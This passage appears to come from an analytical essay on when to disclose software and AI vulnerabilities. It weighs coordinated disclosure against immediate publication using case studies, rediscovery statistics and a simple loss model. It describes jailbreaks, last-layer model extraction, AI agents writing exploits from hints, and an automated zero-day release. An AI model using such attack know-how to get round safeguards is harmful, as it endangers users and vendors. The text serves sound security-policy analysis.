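Arora and colleagues also found that vendors were slower when CERT/CC was not handling the case, and thought that its contacts and analysis might explain the difference. Some of the apparent effect of pressure may therefore come from having a competent intermediary. Patch quality also matters. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* presents a mathematical model in which a planner decides how long a vendor has before the details come out, and that period can affect a patch's quality as well as its timing. The model is theoretical, but it reflects the familiar risk that a vendor in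 a hurry will ship a patch that doesn't work.

Pressure also works only if the vendor can fix the flaw. Small open-source projects may be slow because they have too few people, and whoever found the flaw can then do more by helping than by applying pressure. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 2026) describes an automated system that found 948 vulnerabilities in Linux, each of which would let someone with limited access to a computer take fuller control of it. The system also wrote a patch for every one, and the run cost $1.2 million. Maintainers still have to check such patches, but writing them no longer holds up the repair. By contrast, nobody knows how to fix a jailbreak that works on every known model, though publicity might still push the companies to restrict a feature or stop overstating their safeguards.

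### Warning the people at risk

People who bear a risk have a claim to know about it, however vendors behave, and some can act on the knowledge. For example, a business that learns of prompt injection can stop its AI assistant from reading email from strangers. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, trace similar demands for a "right to know" in debates about AI systems that affect decisions on bail, child custody and health care, and note that the European Union's AI Act includes parts of such a right. The claim to know is stronger where people cannot opt out, as when a government uses an algorithm to distribute welfare.

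Most people will never understand an attack on a language model, however well somebody explains it, and a warning they can't act on may only frighten them. Hall and colleagues answer that the benefit usually reaches people indirectly. Few people who drive over a bridge have read the engineer's calculations, but they are safer because inspectors have. Regulators, auditors and independent experts could do the same for AI. This is a good answer, but it means researchers have to give these experts far more than the news that something is wrong.

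Demonstrating an attack can persuade organisations to act when warnings have not, as happened with anonymised data. In the 1990s and 2000s, companies and public bodies released records about people after removing names, believing that nobody could tell whose records they were. Some experts had already voiced doubts, with little effect. Then researchers identified individuals in data sets from Netflix, AOL and population registers. According to Hall and colleagues, these attacks made organisations take the risk seriously and release such data more cautiously. They also led to research on differential privacy, a mathematical framework for limiting what a published statistic can reveal about any one person. But nobody could recall the data sets that were already public. The attacks did little for the people in them, who were now easier to identify, and mostly benefited people whose data had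 not yet been released.

Limited disclosure, which warns people but leaves out the method, may now give less protection than it used to. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) describes fixing a vulnerability in a web library for the programming language OCaml. Within minutes of posting the proposed fix publicly, Madhavapeddy saw strangers trying the same kind of attack on a live server. Madhavapeddy's own AI agents could also find the exploit from only a rough description of the problem.

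The strangers could have read the fix, which shows where the weakness was, so their speed is little evidence of how quickly someone could work from a vague warning. The experiment with the agents is more relevant, but it concerned one vulnerability in code that anyone can inspect. Attackers trying to reconstruct a jailbreak from a one-line description have no source code to search, though they can try as many prompts as the company allows.

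### Kerckhoffs's principle and the weakness of secrecy

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published *La Cryptographie Militaire*, which set out six requirements for military ciphers. One of them, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without inconvenience. "System" means the method and the equipment. The key, a short piece of information that users choose and can change, stays secret. An army can replace a stolen key in a day, but replacing a cipher that every unit has learned takes much longer. The mathematician Claude Shannon later restated the principle as an assumption for designers, that the enemy knows the system.

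Hall and colleagues grant that hiding how a system works can make it harder to attack, since an attacker first has to work out the design. But they object to relying on secrecy, because designers who do so may become overconfident, and they lose outsiders' criticism. They call the alternative "security by transparency" and treat it as a way of deciding what to tell whom, with no duty to disclose every detail.

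For AI, the principle implies that developers should test a defence against attackers who know exactly how it works. Researchers had claimed that all thirteen defences broken by Tramèr and colleagues could withstand such attackers, so they had already accepted this standard, even if their defences did not meet it. The principle also means that a vendor can't dismiss a report merely because the attack requires inside knowledge of the model.

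Kerckhoffs was telling designers what to build, so his principle does not imply that researchers should publish an exploit for a system that violates it. Once people depend on a badly designed system, its secrecy may be their only protection, and publication removes it before the vendor has replaced it. Hall and colleagues reply that the system is vulnerable whether or not anyone describes the flaw, and that an attacker may find the flaw independently. That is a reason to repair the system quickly, which coordinated disclosure allows.

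Openness works best before anyone relies on a system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology chooses new cryptographic standards through public competitions, in which entrants must publish their full designs and anyone may attack them. Hall and colleagues give the example of an attack on the cryptographic scheme SIDH that also broke SIKE, a leading candidate for protecting data against future quantum computers. Supporters of openness often say that, given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow, but Hall and colleagues repeat Schneier's caveat that people have to actually study the code and developers have to fix the bugs that reviewers find.

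Hall and colleagues think that AI developers can learn from this history, but they identify several differences:

- Training data: in ordinary software the design is separate from users' private data, so publishing the one does not expose the other. A trained model may have memorised some of its training data, and releasing it can release them too.
- Measures of success: developers train and filter models using numerical scores. Once people know the score, they can learn to game it, so openness can make the system itself less useful. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel in security.
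- Repair: some writers think that biosecurity is a better comparison than computer security, because vulnerabilities in both AI and biology are hard to fix.

Language models also differ from ciphers in that their safeguards have no equivalent of the key. A cipher's owner can replace a leaked key, but a developer may have to retrain a model after a jailbreak leaks, and retraining an open-weight model still leaves the old copies in use. The security field's confidence in openness also rests less on measurement than one might expect. Hall and colleagues say that much of the experience behind it survives as folklore and institutional memory, with few written records. That experience deserves weight, but most of it comes from systems that somebody could repair.

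### The exploit release of summer 2026

On 27 June 2026 someone using the name bikini published about fifteen working exploits for open-source software without first telling its maintainers. Poireault (2026) reported in *Researcher Explains Release of Undisclosed Zero-Day Exploits* that the collection, called Exploitarium, had grown to more than thirty by early July. A zero-day is a vulnerability the vendor has had no time to repair. The collection covered the Linux kernel, the programming language PHP, the VLC media player and many other projects.

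The researcher bikini used OpenAI models to automate fuzzing, which feeds a program random or malformed input to make it fail. According to Risky Bulletin's *Researcher drops giant cache of zero-day exploits* (2026), bikini then reviewed the results, typed the exploits by hand, and told readers that the work did not require one of the best models.

Bikini had been through coordinated disclosure before but chose not to use it this time. Bikini told Poireault that publishing without it was "the best way for people to learn" and would draw them into the field. Bikini also said that write-ups of vulnerabilities that vendors had already fixed were less interesting and forced students to install outdated software.

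Teaching people is a real aim, but it hardly required zero-days, since a teacher can prepare an old version of a program for students to practise on. The release also does not fit the argument that publication puts pressure on vendors, because no maintainer had ignored a report. Within days of the release, several projects were working on patches, and by the time of Poireault's report, twelve of the issues, besides the most severe one, had entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Ethan Andrews, a security analyst, wrote 44 rules to help organisations detect attacks that used the exploits.

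Attackers responded too, and were using at least two of the exploits by 30 June, according to SC Media's *Anonymous researcher dumps zero-day exploits for multiple software products* (2026). The most severe vulnerability was in libssh2, a software library for secure remote connections. Another researcher, Tristan Madani, had reported the same vulnerability to VulnCheck, which announced it through formal channels, so the maintainers did not need bikini's release to learn of it. They had a fix in their development version by early July but had not finished an official release, so users had a warning and attackers had the exploit before most users could install a fix.

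The release made the findings easy to check. SC Media reported that others had confirmed the libssh2 vulnerability and one in Gitea, a program for hosting code, as high-risk, but had dismissed some of the other findings as minor. A private report with the same code would have let the maintainers check them first.

The security company LevelBlue (2026) criticised the release as the second within several weeks to bypass coordinated disclosure on a large scale. The earlier campaign had targeted one vendor, whereas this one affected many unrelated projects and was still growing. GitHub, which hosted the collection, suspended it twice over the first weekend. Risky Bulletin expects more such releases as AI tools give researchers more findings than they are willing to report one by one, waiting months for each reply.

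## When publishing an attack helps attackers more than defenders

A team deciding whether to publish an attack needs to know whether attackers or defenders would gain more from it. That depends on the attack, who might use it and what fixes are available. Calling the paper dual use doesn't settle the question, because nearly all research on attacks is dual use.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) offered a way to judge whether publishing a piece of knowledge helps attackers more than defenders. They borrowed the idea of an offence-defence balance from international relations, where scholars use it to compare how easy it is to attack and to defend with a given weapon, such as the machine gun. They considered only deliberate misuse and left out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth and outside scrutiny of laboratories. A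 paper can therefore help attackers more than defenders and still be worth publishing.

### What attackers gain

Publishing an attack makes little difference to attackers who would have discovered it themselves or heard of it from each other. Researchers often also argue that a rival team will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this as a reason to publish because every team could use it. They want each team to ask what it would like the whole field to do. This advice is less convincing for a team acting alone, since holding back prevents nothing if the rival publishes, than for a conference, which can apply one policy to all its authors.

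Whether publishing an attack helps attackers also depends on whether they can use what is published. Some never read research papers, and others can't understand them. A paper may contain everything needed for an attack, or the reader may still need months of work and considerable expense to carry it out. Research meant for defence can help attackers too, since the published design of a detector shows them what to evade.

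Publishing an attack most helps people of moderate skill, who can apply it but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the Goldilocks zone, and who falls within it depends on what researchers release. An insight that only a handful of scientists could have had helps even expert attackers. Working code helps people with little skill, and a trained model helps those who can't afford to train one. Leaving out the code gives only temporary protection, because other researchers often build on the paper and make the attack easier to use.

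### What defenders gain

Defenders, too, may already know what a paper warns about. A warning about a hidden vulnerability can be valuable, but anyone could guess that a program that writes fluent text can write fake reviews. If the warning is new to defenders, its value depends on how many more people start working on a solution because of it.

A solution may not exist. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a small change would remove the weakness or whether the weakness lies in the system's basic design. They also ask whether defenders could detect the attack, whether detection would be enough to stop or deter it, and whether the attack would overwhelm any defence. Even if a solution exists, it has to reach the people at risk. A website's owner can fix the site for everyone by changing its code, but some solutions require millions of people to replace equipment or change their habits.

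Publishing a software vulnerability tends to help defenders because the flaw is usually easy to fix. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks that removes it completely, and automatic updates deliver the patch. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, published a way to work out a building's master key from the key to a single door. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand in buildings around the world. Locksmiths called the publication irresponsible, although publishing such attacks was normal practice in computer security.

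Nuclear engineering differs from software even more. The design of a uranium centrifuge helps a country make a bomb, but it doesn't help anyone build a better shelter.

### Why openness may protect less in AI

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that misuse of AI often exploits the way people live together, which is much harder to change than code. Criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive over the telephone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit nobody would want to remove. Telling the public to distrust what it hears and reads may also lead people to stop believing things that are true.

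Many researchers hoped that software could detect AI-generated material, and that publishing a model would help others build detectors. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that attackers can adjust their output until the detector misses it, and that even a good detector may be impractical. To catch cloned voices, for example, a telephone company might have to monitor private calls, and it would sometimes flag ordinary ones. They added that the defenders are often large technology companies, whose many AI researchers are more likely than most attackers to make the same discovery themselves and so gain less from reading about it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

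The argument has several weak points. It mostly concerns people using AI against other people, whereas much AI security research concerns attacks on AI systems themselves or weaknesses in ordinary software. A vulnerability that an AI model finds in Linux is still a software vulnerability, so by Shevlane and Dafoe's own account, disclosure will often favour defenders once the vendor has had time to prepare a patch. Also, not all defenders are large companies that might discover the attack first.

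The framework also assigns no weights to its factors, so two teams could agree on every factor and still disagree about the overall effect of publishing. Shevlane and Dafoe provide no measurements that would settle the disagreement. They call their analysis preliminary, and it is most useful as a list of questions to investigate.

### The staged release of GPT-2

Their main example was the 2019 dispute over GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text in plausible English. When OpenAI announced it that February, the company published a small version but held back the larger ones, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. It planned to release them in stages and called this an experiment in responsible disclosure, a term from computer security.

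Critics of OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 also borrowed arguments from computer security. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and published its code. They argued that malicious people could easily build such a model themselves and that defenders needed to study the threat. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first objected to OpenAI's delay by saying that these models were not dangerous. When Salesforce released its own model in full, he said that they did carry dangers and that this was a reason for openness. Two master's students at Brown University reproduced GPT-2 and released their version to show that holding it back was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, pointed out that embargoes on software vulnerabilities often last only about a month.

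Shevlane and Dafoe replied that an embargo gives a vendor time to write a patch, but society had no equivalent. Neither side could assume that a rule from software would work for AI.

The critics were right that others could reproduce GPT-2, since two students did so before OpenAI had released the largest version. GPT-2 did not visibly cause the flood of fake text that OpenAI had feared. When OpenAI released the full model in November 2019, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

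The fear was better founded for later models. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle vulnerability reports for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, described one small case in a comment quoted by Willison (2026). Reports rose from two or three a week to about ten, and all the extra ones were AI-written junk. Shevlane and Dafoe had warned against judging a single paper by the limits of its own model. In 2019 some people said GPT-2 was harmless because its output was hard to steer, but by the time Shevlane and Dafoe published, Grover and the Salesforce model could already write to a given title.

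It is much harder to say whether OpenAI's nine-month staged release of GPT-2 did any good. The model may have been too weak to cause much harm however OpenAI released it, and nobody used the time to make society measurably less vulnerable to fake text. The episode supports the advice to look ahead to later models better than it supports staged release.

### A simple model of the choice

The simple model below uses invented numbers to illustrate how some of these factors interact. It compares publishing a flaw immediately with keeping it secret until it is fixed.

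Let L be the loss per day while attackers know about the flaw and systems are unrepaired. If the team publishes at once, attackers know about the flaw from the first day and the repair takes Tp days, so the loss is L × Tp. If the team keeps the flaw secret, the repair takes Ts days, which may be longer than Tp because fewer people are working on it and nobody is pressing the vendor. Some attacker may know about the flaw anyway for a fraction r of that time, which makes the loss r × L × Ts.

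Immediate publication therefore causes less loss if r is above Tp ÷ Ts. The daily loss L cancels out, so a more serious flaw increases the loss from a wrong decision but doesn't change which decision is right.

Suppose that a repair takes 10 days after publication and 90 days under secrecy. The threshold is then 10 ÷ 90, or about 0.11.

| Share of the secret period in which an attacker has the flaw (r) | Loss if published at once | Loss under secrecy | Lower loss |
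|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 × L | 4.5 × L | Secrecy |
| 0.11 | 10 × L | About 10 × L | Roughly equal |
| 0.5 | 10 × L | 45 × L | Publication |

If nobody can repair the flaw, both periods last as long as people use the system. Since r can't exceed 1, publication never does less harm than secrecy in this model. A team that wants to publish must point to another benefit, such as a warning that leads users to keep sensitive work off the system.

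The model's largest omission is the number of attackers, because it assumes the same daily loss whether one attacker knows the flaw or everybody does. If publication attracted enough new attackers to multiply the daily loss by five, the total loss from publishing would be 50 × L, and secrecy would lead to slightly less loss even with r at 0.5. Those new attackers are the people in the Goldilocks zone, so publishing a working exploit would probably produce a larger multiplier than publishing a description.

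The model also treats repair as a single event that always succeeds. In practice, Tp has to run until users have installed the patch, as the worms of 2001 showed. Patches can also fail. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, had two leading AI models write patches for six serious vulnerabilities. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack without breaking anything else, and few did. The models often closed some routes and missed others, which can leave users exposed after everyone believes the vulnerability is fixed.

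The model also leaves out future behaviour. A vendor that expects publication may build safer products, but *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, an older cost-benefit paper, found no good data for this effect and also considered only immediate costs and benefits. The model includes only two options, although most teams could warn the vendor and set a deadline.

### How often someone else finds the same flaw

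r depends on rediscovery, which is when someone else independently finds the same vulnerability. The two main studies, done before AI took over much of the searching, found that rediscovery was fairly uncommon.

A study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, used 207 exploits that a private group had developed between 2002 and 2016. According to Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, the chance that outsiders would discover the vulnerability behind a given exploit was 5.7% within a year and less than 1% within 90 days. Exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years before their vulnerabilities became public. The study counted only discoveries that became public, so it missed any attacker who found the same vulnerability and kept it secret.

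In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) searched records of more than 2,600 vulnerabilities for duplicate reports from different people. They found that 12.7% had at least one, with rates ranging from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for the Android operating system. For those two products, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. A well-known case of rediscovery is Heartbleed, a vulnerability in the encryption library OpenSSL that went unnoticed for years until two teams found it within days of each other.

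Both figures can be used to estimate r. Based on RAND's numbers, r over a 90-day embargo would be below 0.01, far under the threshold of 0.11. If everyone who was second to find a flaw in Herr and colleagues' data had been an attacker who found it on the first day, r would be 0.127, just over the threshold. Most of these people found the flaw later and reported it so that it could be fixed, so the real value was probably lower, unless many attackers were finding the same flaws without reporting them.

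By 2026, however, maintainers were seeing more duplicate reports. In an April comment, Tarreau said that the kernel list was getting five to ten reports a day, most of them now correct, and that it received duplicates every day, which it had never had before. According to iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable versions, saw different groups report the same bug within the few days it takes to merge a fix. In the mailing-list thread *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bagnall (2026), a developer of the widely used file-sharing program Samba, estimated that perhaps a third of its valid security bugs were reported more than once. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) also reports more rediscovery and gives it as a reason for shorter deadlines, but publishes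 no rate.

The one-third figure for Samba is one developer's estimate. If attackers searched the way these reporters do, and the second discovery came, on average, halfway through a 90-day embargo, r would be about 0.17. That is above the threshold, but a shorter embargo would still do less harm than immediate publication, because cutting the secret period to 30 days would raise the threshold to 0.33.

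An attacker using one AI model may miss most of the issues that a defender using a different model finds. Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* that the security company Echo had three models search the same three open-source projects, using the same instructions and checks. After Echo removed repeats and false alarms, 121 potential issues remained. Only one was found by all three models, 20 were found by two, and the other 100 were found by just one.

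The test and the maintainers' reports are compatible. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, complained about researchers running the same AI tools on the same code, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*, whereas Echo compared different tools. Far more people also search Linux than an ordinary code library, and among thousands of searchers, some will find the same flaw even if any two rarely do. A determined attacker can also run several models, and Echo's three searches cost about $355 in total. A team that has found a flaw in a famous project with a popular AI tool should assume a much higher r than one that has found a flaw in obscure software by an unusual method.

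### How soon attackers use what they learn

Attackers never seem to use most published software vulnerabilities, although the model assumes that they use a published flaw at once. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 vulnerabilities that VulnCheck first recorded as exploited in the first half of 2026. That was 1.4% of the number published in the same six months, down from 2.7% in late 2023. The ratio was still about 1.4% in mid-November, when more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been published that year, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*. The ratio doesn't measure the share that attackers will ever exploit, because they often start months or years after publication and some attacks go unnoticed.

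The number of known vulnerabilities has grown much faster than the number exploited. About 200 were exploited within a month of publication in the first half of 2026, almost the same as in 2024 and 2025. Those found with the help of AI were no more dangerous than others, with 14 of 1,061 exploited. Garrity concludes that AI discovery has so far helped defenders more than attackers and that much of the alarm was hype.

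These figures don't show that publishing without warning is safe. Vendors had already fixed many of the vulnerabilities in the catalogue by the time the details came out, which is one reason attackers ignored them. The rate of exploitation also varies widely. A third of the exploited vulnerabilities were in content management systems, the software behind many websites, so a team that finds a flaw in a popular website plug-in has more cause to worry than the 1.4% average suggests.

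Estimates vary widely on how quickly attackers exploit the vulnerabilities they do want. In VulnCheck's data, the median time from publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. An adviser at the security firm Recorded Future told Carrier Management (2026) that the average time attackers took had fallen from 72 hours to 24. Madhavapeddy cites an average of minus seven days from Google's M-Trends report, meaning that exploitation now typically begins before there is a patch.

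Figures this far apart must measure different things. The median and average of the same data can differ greatly, because a few vulnerabilities that attackers used in secret for months will pull the average below zero. In VulnCheck's data, 23% of the exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 were under attack on or before the day they were published, down from 29% in 2025. Secrecy had already failed for that group, which was only about one for every 300 vulnerabilities published in the period, though the count leaves out attacks that nobody has detected.

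Fast attacks matter more for planning than the median case. Madhavapeddy mentions marimo, a programming tool that attackers tried to exploit nine hours after a public warning, even though nobody had published an exploit. Few organisations install patches that quickly.

### When a hint is enough

The marimo case suggests that attackers can now do much of the work that a careful publication leaves out. The clearest example is Madhavapeddy's experiment with the OCaml web library in August 2026. Before posting the fix, Madhavapeddy asked an AI agent to look for similar problems in the affected code. Anthropic's Claude Fable refused because of its security safeguards. DeepSeek V4 Pro complied and found several related problems, and the agent wrote a working exploit in under a minute.

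The agent had more to go on than the rumour in Madhavapeddy's title. It knew where to look and what kind of mistake to look for, and nobody ran it without the hint for comparison. Madhavapeddy cites an earlier experiment that tested an agent both ways. Fang and colleagues gave a GPT-4 agent fifteen known vulnerabilities, and it exploited 87% of them with the public description but only 7% without it. The sample was small, and newer models find far more vulnerabilities without help. A hint therefore gives attackers less of an advantage now, but only because they depend less on publication.

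Attackers don't need AI to find vulnerabilities through public code changes. In May 2026, developers were repairing a Linux vulnerability called Dirty Frag under an embargo due to end on 12 May. iTnews reports that five days before that date, someone unaware of the embargo noticed a closely related weakness in a public change to the code and published it. The original finder then disclosed Dirty Frag before all the patches were ready. Developers usually repair open-source software in public, so a repair can reveal a vulnerability before its planned disclosure.

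In the model, a detailed hint can push r towards 1 while the repair still takes as long as it would under secrecy. A team that announces a flaw early but withholds the method may therefore do much of the harm of publishing it. It would be safer to say nothing specific until users can act on the warning.

Jeremy Stanley, an engineer at the Open Infrastructure Foundation, was tempted to go further, treating anything found with a language model as easy for others to find and no longer keeping it secret. Greg Dahlman, another developer, objected that AI has made bugs easier to find without making repairs equally fast, and that dropping embargoes won't change this. Dahlman's argument is stronger wherever the number of maintainers limits repair, because publication then adds attackers while barely changing Tp. Bagnall adds that AI makes it easier to turn a patch into an exploit, so it matters more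 than before that everyone receives the patch at the same time.

### Attacks on models

The evidence from software applies directly to the ordinary programs around AI models, which vendors can patch like any other program. Garrity found 28 exploited vulnerabilities in AI products. One of these products was LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, where attackers stole login details and installed software to mine cryptocurrency.

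Much less of this applies to attacks on the models themselves. The rediscovery rates come from lists in which maintainers record every report and mark the duplicates. No comparable record exists across AI companies, so nobody can say how often two people find the same jailbreak. There is reason to expect it happens a lot, since anyone with an account can try prompts all day, but an elaborate attack that needs access to a model's parameters might stay private for much longer. Echo's finding that different models notice different bugs doesn't help here either, because it concerned models used to search for bugs rather than attacks on models.

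The delay between publication and use is probably shorter for jailbreaks than for software vulnerabilities. Turning a description of a software bug into an exploit takes work, even for an AI model, but a published jailbreak prompt is already an exploit that people can copy without any skill. The 1.4% ratio isn't reassuring about jailbreaks, because it comes from a catalogue of software vulnerabilities, most of which would take effort to exploit and give attackers nothing they want.

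Models differ most from software in how they are repaired. A company that runs its own model can block a published prompt for all users within hours, faster than most software patches spread. But if the weakness lies in how the model learned to respond, attackers can reword the prompt to get around the block. In the loss model above, the block lowers the daily loss for a while but doesn't end it. Even this block isn't possible for an open-weight model, so the calculation for an unrepairable flaw applies.

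Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to assess a line of research as a whole is particularly important for automated attacks, because a program that generates jailbreaks can be used against future models even if any single jailbreak soon stops working. They suggest that researchers put extra effort into defensive tools and guidance and publish those first, or share some material only with other scientists. For a jailbreak generator, the team could release a set of test results and a filter trained on them, but withhold the generator. Attackers could still use the filter to check which of their own prompts get through, so the team would do better to give the filter to AI companies than to publish it.

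## How coordinated disclosure works and where it fails for AI

Coordinated disclosure works if the vendor can fix the flaw before the deadline and users can then install the fix. Vendors of ordinary software can usually produce a fix in time, but makers of AI models often can't.

### From private report to technical details

People who find vulnerabilities typically give vendors 90 days to fix them before publishing. According to Tech Brew, Google's strict use of this deadline led to a quarrel with Microsoft in 2015. AI companies now send vulnerability reports as well as receive them. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) sets out the policy OpenAI adopted in June 2025 for reporting vulnerabilities to other vendors. Anthropic's models find thousands of vulnerabilities in other people's software, and in November 2026 the company shortened its deadlines for reports it sends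 on or after 1 January 2027.

The new rules appear in Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. They apply to open-source software and to closed-source software that the company has permission to test. The process runs as follows:

1. Private report: a human researcher generally confirms the finding before Anthropic sends it to the maintainer. The report states that AI found the problem and, where possible, includes a suggested patch.
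2. Confirmation: the maintainer works out whether the report is correct and how serious the problem is. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) suggests asking what the weakness is, who could trigger it and from where, and what an attacker would achieve. If the maintainer and Anthropic disagree about severity, Anthropic usually accepts the maintainer's view.
3. Repair: the maintainer writes a patch, or corrects the suggested one, and tests it. The two sides also agree when to release it. The PHP Foundation warns that the private advisory in which maintainers prepare a fix has no field for an embargo date, so both sides have to remember what they agreed.
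4. Escalation: if the maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator such as CERT/CC. The deadline keeps running.
5. Deadline: the maintainer has 30 days for a critical or high-severity vulnerability and 45 days for any other. Anthropic may add 14 days if the maintainer is making progress and asks for more time. If attackers are already using the vulnerability, the deadline is 7 days, with a possible extension of another 7.
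6. Publication: Anthropic makes the vulnerability public when the deadline expires or a patch comes out, whichever happens first.
7. Release of details: Anthropic generally waits 30 days after the patch before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install it. It may publish sooner if the details are already public, or later if the patch is unusually hard to deploy.

The changes, which Anthropic announced on 16 November, affect most of the time limits:

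| Time limit | Reports before 2027 | Reports from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation if nobody replies | 30 days | 15 days |
| Deadline for critical and high severity | 90 days | 30 days |
| Deadline for everything else | 90 days | 45 days |
| Deadline under active exploitation | 7 days | 7 days |
| Wait between patch and full details | 45 days | 30 days |

Suppose Anthropic reports a high-severity vulnerability on 4 January 2027. If nobody answers, it looks for a coordinator on 19 January and publishes on 3 February. If the maintainer releases a patch on 25 January, Anthropic publishes the full details on 24 February.

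Anthropic's rules are less clear when there is no patch. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity criticised the earlier version for promising in one place to share details after 90 days or when a patch is released, and in another to withhold full details until 45 days after a patch. The new version makes the same two promises with shorter periods. Anthropic probably means to publish a notice first and the full details later. But the second period only begins once a patch exists, so the rules don't settle how much Anthropic would reveal about a vulnerability that is still unpatched at its deadline. That question would come up often for people who find flaws in AI models.

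### The burden on maintainers

Anthropic's second reason for the shorter deadlines, after more frequent rediscovery, is that AI can now help write fixes. Anthropic will still negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure, and for vulnerabilities that require changing a shared technical standard.

Anthropic's own figures only partly support the idea that repairs have become faster. Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 possible vulnerabilities on its disclosure dashboard by 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94% to be real. Maintainers of 680 projects had received 5,087 reports, of which they had acknowledged 3,635 and patched 629, about 12% of those received. That share will rise, because some reports were only days old, and Anthropic may not know of every fix. Still, besides writing a patch, a maintainer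 has to understand the problem, check that the patch doesn't break other people's programs, and publish a new version.

Many maintainers are volunteers, and even better-resourced organisations such as MITRE, which runs the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, are struggling. MITRE has admitted that it can't keep up with the reports, according to CyberScoop's *Zero days, zero order*. Anthropic says it will agree on a pace with maintainers before sending a large batch, and offers some of them free scans and six months' free use of its models. These measures should help, but more than 60% of the reports on the dashboard went to maintainers without a check by an outside firm, sometimes at the maintainers' request, so they had to identify any false alarms themselves.

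Anthropic has also missed its own deadlines for publishing vulnerabilities. In June, Garrity found ten vulnerabilities that had passed the 90-day limit without publication, and counted 168 more that would reach it within a month. In November, Anthropic confirmed that some serious vulnerabilities were overdue and gave the maintainers of the affected software 30 more days. The delay may well have protected users from attackers, but it also left them without a warning. Maintainers who see deadlines pass without publication also have less reason to take the next one seriously.

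### A disclosure that worked

Coordinated disclosure can work for AI when the vendor can remove the weakness without changing the model. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) showed that ordinary paying users could extract the last layer of some commercial language models. This layer turns the model's internal calculations into a score for each word or word fragment that could come next. For less than $20, the researchers copied the whole layer from two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage. They also worked out the internal width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had kept secret, and estimated that copying its last layer would cost less than $2,000.

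The layer is a small part of a model and is not enough to run a rival chatbot. The result mattered because companies had assumed that outsiders who could only send queries would learn nothing exact about a model's parameters.

Carlini and colleagues asked OpenAI for permission before extracting anything from its models, worked with the company to confirm the result, and then deleted the data. They notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, along with several that weren't, in case a variant of the attack worked on them. OpenAI and Google changed what their services let users request, which made the attack harder or more expensive. The researchers then published the method in full.

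Other scientists could check and build on the work. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) suggests that nobody has extended the attack past the last layer because the outputs don't expose the deeper layers in the same way. If this is right, the fear that publication would quickly lead to the theft of whole models was mistaken, although nobody could have been sure of that in 2024.

The circumstances were unusually favourable for coordinated disclosure. The weakness depended on optional features of the interface, which the companies could restrict for all users at once. The attack also threatened the companies' own secrets, which gave them a strong reason to act. Most of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind and one worked at OpenAI, whereas a student with the same finding might not have known whom to contact.

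### When there is nothing to install

Vendors have no lasting fix for most jailbreaks. But they can block known prompts, add a filter or switch off a risky feature, and each of these may justify keeping the jailbreak secret for a few weeks.

If the attack still works at the deadline, an extension helps only if the vendor has something more to try. A finder could instead ask for specific measures that the vendor can finish by the deadline, such as a filter and a public statement of what the safeguards can't do. The finder could disclose the flaw's existence on that date and decide separately whether to release the method.

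Retraining might sometimes remove the weakness, but it is hard to complete in 30 days. A software patch may change only a few lines of code, which a maintainer can read. Retraining changes parameters throughout the model, so the company has to check that the model is still useful and that its other safeguards still work. A company with a new model due in a few months may reasonably prefer to fix the weakness in that model, which means users of the current one have to wait.

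Finders also have difficulty checking the result. Cattell and colleagues point out that once a company has fixed a hosted model, nobody outside the company can reproduce the original problem, because the old version is gone. A finder who hasn't kept good records may be unable to show that the problem existed. The developers Longpre and colleagues consulted wanted reports to state the model, its version, how the finder accessed it and from which country. Most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name, or leave the other details to a free-text box.

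A private report about an open-weight model has some value even though old copies stay in use, because the maker can improve the next version and websites that host the model can add warnings. But researchers wait 30 days after a patch to release full details because most users have installed the patch by then. If many people keep running the old model, releasing the details after 30 days is as dangerous as releasing them immediately.

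### What vendors count as a vulnerability

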